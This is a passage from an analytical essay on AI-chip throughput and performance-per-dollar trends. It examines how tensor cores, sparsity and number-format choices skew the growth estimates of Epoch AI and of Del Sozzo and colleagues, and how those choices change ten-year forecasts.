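| FP16, tensor cores, dense | 2,250 | 6,400 | 1.4 |
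| FP16, tensor cores, sparse | 4,500 | 12,900 | 1.3 |
| FP4, tensor cores, dense | 14,000 | 40,000 | 1.2 |

(The 80 teraflops are for the slightly faster GB300 version, and the other figures are for the B300.)

Dense FP16 throughput doubled 12.7 times in 18 years, while FP32 throughput on ordinary cores doubled only 7.8 times. Tensor cores and the shorter format account for the remaining 4.8 doublings, or 38% of the total. Their effect is much larger than that of sparsity, and it is present even in a series that appears to compare chips at one precision.

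Epoch AI's hardware data have a different problem. Epoch AI reports that 16-bit throughput grew 36% a year across chips from many vendors, doubling every 2.3 years. It lists FP16 rates in one column and 16-bit tensor-core rates in another. For two Nvidia chips, the entries in teraflops are:

| Column | H100 SXM | B200 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP32 | 67 | 62 | 0.9 |
| FP16 | 130 | 2,200 | 17 |
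| FP16 or BF16 on tensor cores | 990 | 2,200 | 2.2 |

The B200's entry in the FP16 column is almost certainly its tensor-core rate, because its ordinary cores can't be 17 times as fast as the H100's in FP16 when they are slightly slower in FP32. The same is true of Blackwell Ultra's entry. AMD's MI250X and MI300A also have identical figures in the FP16 and tensor-core FP16 columns.

One such entry can badly distort a short series. The FP16 column gives a doubling time of 2.5 years from the P100 to the H100, but 1.2 years if the series ends with the B200 instead.

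The effect on a fit to the whole column is smaller but still noticeable. A log-linear fit to its 84 entries gives growth of 36% a year, the same as Epoch's published rate, so Epoch probably used these data. Replacing the two Blackwell chips' tensor-core rates with estimates for their ordinary cores lowers growth to about 30% a year and raises the doubling time to 2.6 years. The estimates assume that these cores run FP16 at twice their FP32 rate, as the H100's do. Correcting the AMD entries would probably lower growth further. A fit to the tensor-core column alone gives about 33%. The mixed column therefore grows faster than either kind of unit alone, because some of its newest entries are for tensor cores, the faster kind.

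### Whether to pool tensor cores with ordinary cores

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their dense growth rates with those of Epoch AI:

| Quantity | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FP16 throughput | 62% | 36% |
| FP32 throughput | 51% | 28% |
| FP16 throughput per dollar | 41% | 30% |
| FP32 throughput per dollar | 31% | 30% |

Precision doesn't explain the whole gap, since each row compares figures with the same nominal format. Epoch's data cover about 170 devices, including gaming cards and rarely used chips from small vendors, while Del Sozzo and colleagues include only Nvidia's data-center GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues also pool tensor cores with ordinary cores in one series and use the faster rate, whereas Epoch tries to separate them.

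The argument for pooling is that both kinds of unit compete for space on the same chip. On the B300, for example, Nvidia traded double-precision units for FP4 throughput. A series that covers only the ordinary cores leaves out the part of the chip that Nvidia chose to improve, which does most AI computation. Del Sozzo and colleagues make the same criticism of a study by Baily and colleagues, which found that throughput grew only 23% a year. That study used FP32 rates on ordinary cores and included chips for laptops and desktops.

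The argument for separating the tensor-core gain from the underlying trend is that a chip designer can introduce tensor cores only once. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI reported that FP32 throughput doubled every 2.3 years, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 2.6 years. It gave no growth rate for FP16 on tensor cores because only eight chips in its sample had them, and it treated the roughly eightfold gain from FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores as a separate jump. Epoch AI made the same distinction when it introduced its hardware database, where it put growth in raw operations per second at about 20% a year and described tensor cores and shorter formats as further improvements.

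Pooling probably explains more of the gap in throughput growth than the choice of chips does. From the C870 to Blackwell Ultra, FP32 throughput on ordinary cores grew 35% a year, which is close to Epoch's rates even though both chips are Nvidia data-center GPUs. If the choice of chips were the main cause, this rate should have been much closer to 51%, although two chips are weak evidence.

The near-agreement on FP32 per dollar looks like a coincidence. Throughput grew much faster in the Nvidia sample, but so did prices.

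Pooling is right for measuring how much faster matrix multiplication has become, since anyone with a V100 would use its tensor cores for it. A forecast needs a series that excludes the switch to tensor cores. From the V100 in 2017 to the B300 in 2025, dense FP16 throughput on tensor cores rose 18-fold, doubling every 1.9 years. The pooled series' fitted doubling time of 1.43 years is therefore too short for a forecast if nothing like the tensor core appears again. But 1.9 years may be too long, because the series ends with the B300, which Nvidia improved only in FP4.

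### Estimates of performance per dollar

Older estimates of performance per dollar already varied with the number format. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, found that FP32 throughput per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 91 GPUs with FP16 figures, the doubling time was 2.30 years (1.69 to 3.62). The FP16 interval is too wide to tell whether the format made a difference.

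The same study lists results from Bergal (2019) that diverge much more. Performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years in FP32 and every 3.0 years in FP16, but every 1.8 years when Bergal counted FP16 rates for fused multiply-add instructions. Epoch considered the last result unreliable because it used nine data points. The 2023 study put the FP32 doubling time at 2.1 years for 33 chips used in machine learning.

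In its August 2026 estimate, Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them. Chip models are therefore weighted by their sales rather than equally. The data cover 24 chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% interval 36–66%), doubling every 1.7 years (1.4–2.3).

Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to H100s and H200s. It then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Blackwell chips.

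This result isn't directly comparable with the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for dense FP16. Epoch adjusts for inflation and they do not. Without the adjustment, Epoch's rate is 45%. Epoch also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what these companies pay their manufacturers, which makes those chips look cheaper than Nvidia's.

The scale differs too. Epoch measures performance in TPP, which credits Blackwell Ultra with its unusually high FP4 rate.

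### Counting the GB300 at 16 bits

The GB300 accounted for more than half of spending in the last quarter of Epoch's data, so its score strongly affects the trend. Its TPP is 60,000 in FP4 (15,000 trillion operations per second times 4 bits) but 40,000 at 16 bits. Dividing its score by 1.5 therefore shows what the trend would be for buyers who work in BF16 or FP8.

Measured in TPP, a GB300 offers 32% more performance per dollar than a GB200. After the correction to 16-bit throughput, it offers 12% less, because it costs about 13% more and is no faster.

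Epoch's table lists spending and relative performance per dollar for each main chip, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. The quarterly average weights each chip's relative performance per dollar by the spending on that chip.

| Quarter | GB300 in TPP | GB300 at 16 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2023 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 2.27 | 1.91 |
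| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.32 | 1.91 |

Over the 2.75 years from the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar rose 2.54-fold with Epoch's scores, doubling every 2.0 years. With the GB300 scored at 16 bits instead, it rose 2.08-fold, doubling every 2.6 years. On that scoring, it stopped rising in the second half of 2025, when the GB300 became the best-selling chip.

Epoch's doubling time of 1.7 years comes from a line fitted to all 12 quarters, and is shorter than the 2.0 years found by comparing the first and last. Average performance per dollar was unusually high in the first quarter because nearly a third of spending went to chips in the "Other" group, which includes most of Google's and AMD's and offered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's. The average then fell as H100 sales grew. The first quarter lies 29% above the fitted line and the last only 9% above it, so comparing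 just these two quarters understates growth. Fitting the line again with the GB300 at 16 bits gives growth of 40% a year, or a doubling time of 2.0 years.

The last row below counts Blackwell's FP4 operations at full value, without TPP's adjustment for bit width. This doubles the scores of the GB200 and the GB300 relative to the H100 and leaves the scores of all other chips unchanged.

| How Blackwell chips count | Doubling time from first and last quarters (years) | Fitted growth per year | Fitted doubling time (years) |
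| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB300 at 16 bits | 2.6 | 40% | 2.0 |
| TPP, as in Epoch's estimate | 2.0 | 49% | 1.7 |
| Both chips at their full FP4 rate | 1.3 | 88% | 1.1 |

Every row uses the same chips, prices and sales. TPP, the middle option, gives a result much closer to the 16-bit one than to the full FP4 one. The corrected rate of 40% lies within Epoch's interval of 36–66%, but that interval reflects scatter between quarters and doesn't account for a different choice of scale.

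The full correction would be slightly larger, because the "Other" group contains AMD's MI355X, whose TPP is also 50% above its 16-bit score. The estimate also depends on how Google's and AMD's chips are treated. For the Nvidia chips that the table lists by name, the change of scale still lengthens the doubling time between the first and last quarters, from 1.8 years in TPP to 2.5 years with the GB300 at 16 bits.

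Epoch's comparison over a longer period shows a similar but smaller shift. Epoch calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, a doubling every 1.7 years. At 16 bits the gain is about 25-fold, a doubling every 1.9 years. The factor of 1.5 has less effect here because it is spread over nine years.

Which result to use depends on the buyer. For developers who trained in BF16 or FP8 in 2025, gains followed the 16-bit trend. TPP overstates their gain from the GB300, but it understates Blackwell's gain for companies that run 4-bit models and are limited by arithmetic. For most purchases through 2025, 40% is probably closer to the gain in training, and 49% is a reasonable compromise if inference also matters.

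### Why 16-bit and 8-bit trends are about to separate

Until 2025, the choice between 16-bit and 8-bit throughput made little difference to estimated doubling times. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave FP8 and FP4 out of their study because they expect trends in smaller formats to follow the FP16 trend.

That no longer holds for Rubin, whose FP8 throughput rose far more than its BF16 throughput. The table compares Rubin with the H100, using 2026 and 2022 as their respective release years.

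| Figure | H100 (petaflops) | Rubin (petaflops) | Gain | Doubling time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense BF16 | 0.99 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Dense FP8 | 1.98 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| Headline (sparse FP8, then sparse NVFP4) | 3.96 | 50 | 12.6 | 1.1 |

The first two rows are both proper comparisons at a common precision, yet one doubling time is more than 50% longer than the other. The BF16 series will understate progress for the many developers who train in FP8. An FP8 series for Nvidia's data-center chips can't start before 2022 unless it uses INT8 or FP16 figures for earlier chips, which would bring back the hidden format changes described above. The best remedy is to publish both series, state the format and unit behind every point, and mark the years in which either changes.

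### Ten years ahead

Small differences in annual growth lead to very different forecasts. This table extends the dense and sparse FP16 trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

| Years ahead | Gain at 62.3% a year (dense) | Gain at 73% a year (sparse) | Sparse gain divided by dense gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 11 | 15 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 127 | 240 | 1.9 |

The two projections can't both be right. A sparse FP16 peak is now twice the dense one, and after ten years at these rates it would be 3.8 times as high, but 2:4 sparsity limits the ratio to 2. Even if dense throughput rises 127-fold, the sparse figure will rise by about the same factor, not 240-fold. The extra growth comes from treating a one-time jump in 2020 as if it would happen again.

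The dense forecast may be too high as well. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at these rates, because shorter number formats and multi-die packages bring short-term gains that may soon run out.

This error would lead a buyer to budget too little. If performance per dollar grew at Epoch's 49% a year, a dollar would buy 54 times as much performance after ten years, compared with 29 times at the 40% that results from counting the GB300 at 16 bits. A company that planned on the first rate and got the second would have to spend 1.9 times as much as planned in the tenth year to get the computing power it expected, or wait almost two more years for prices to fall enough.
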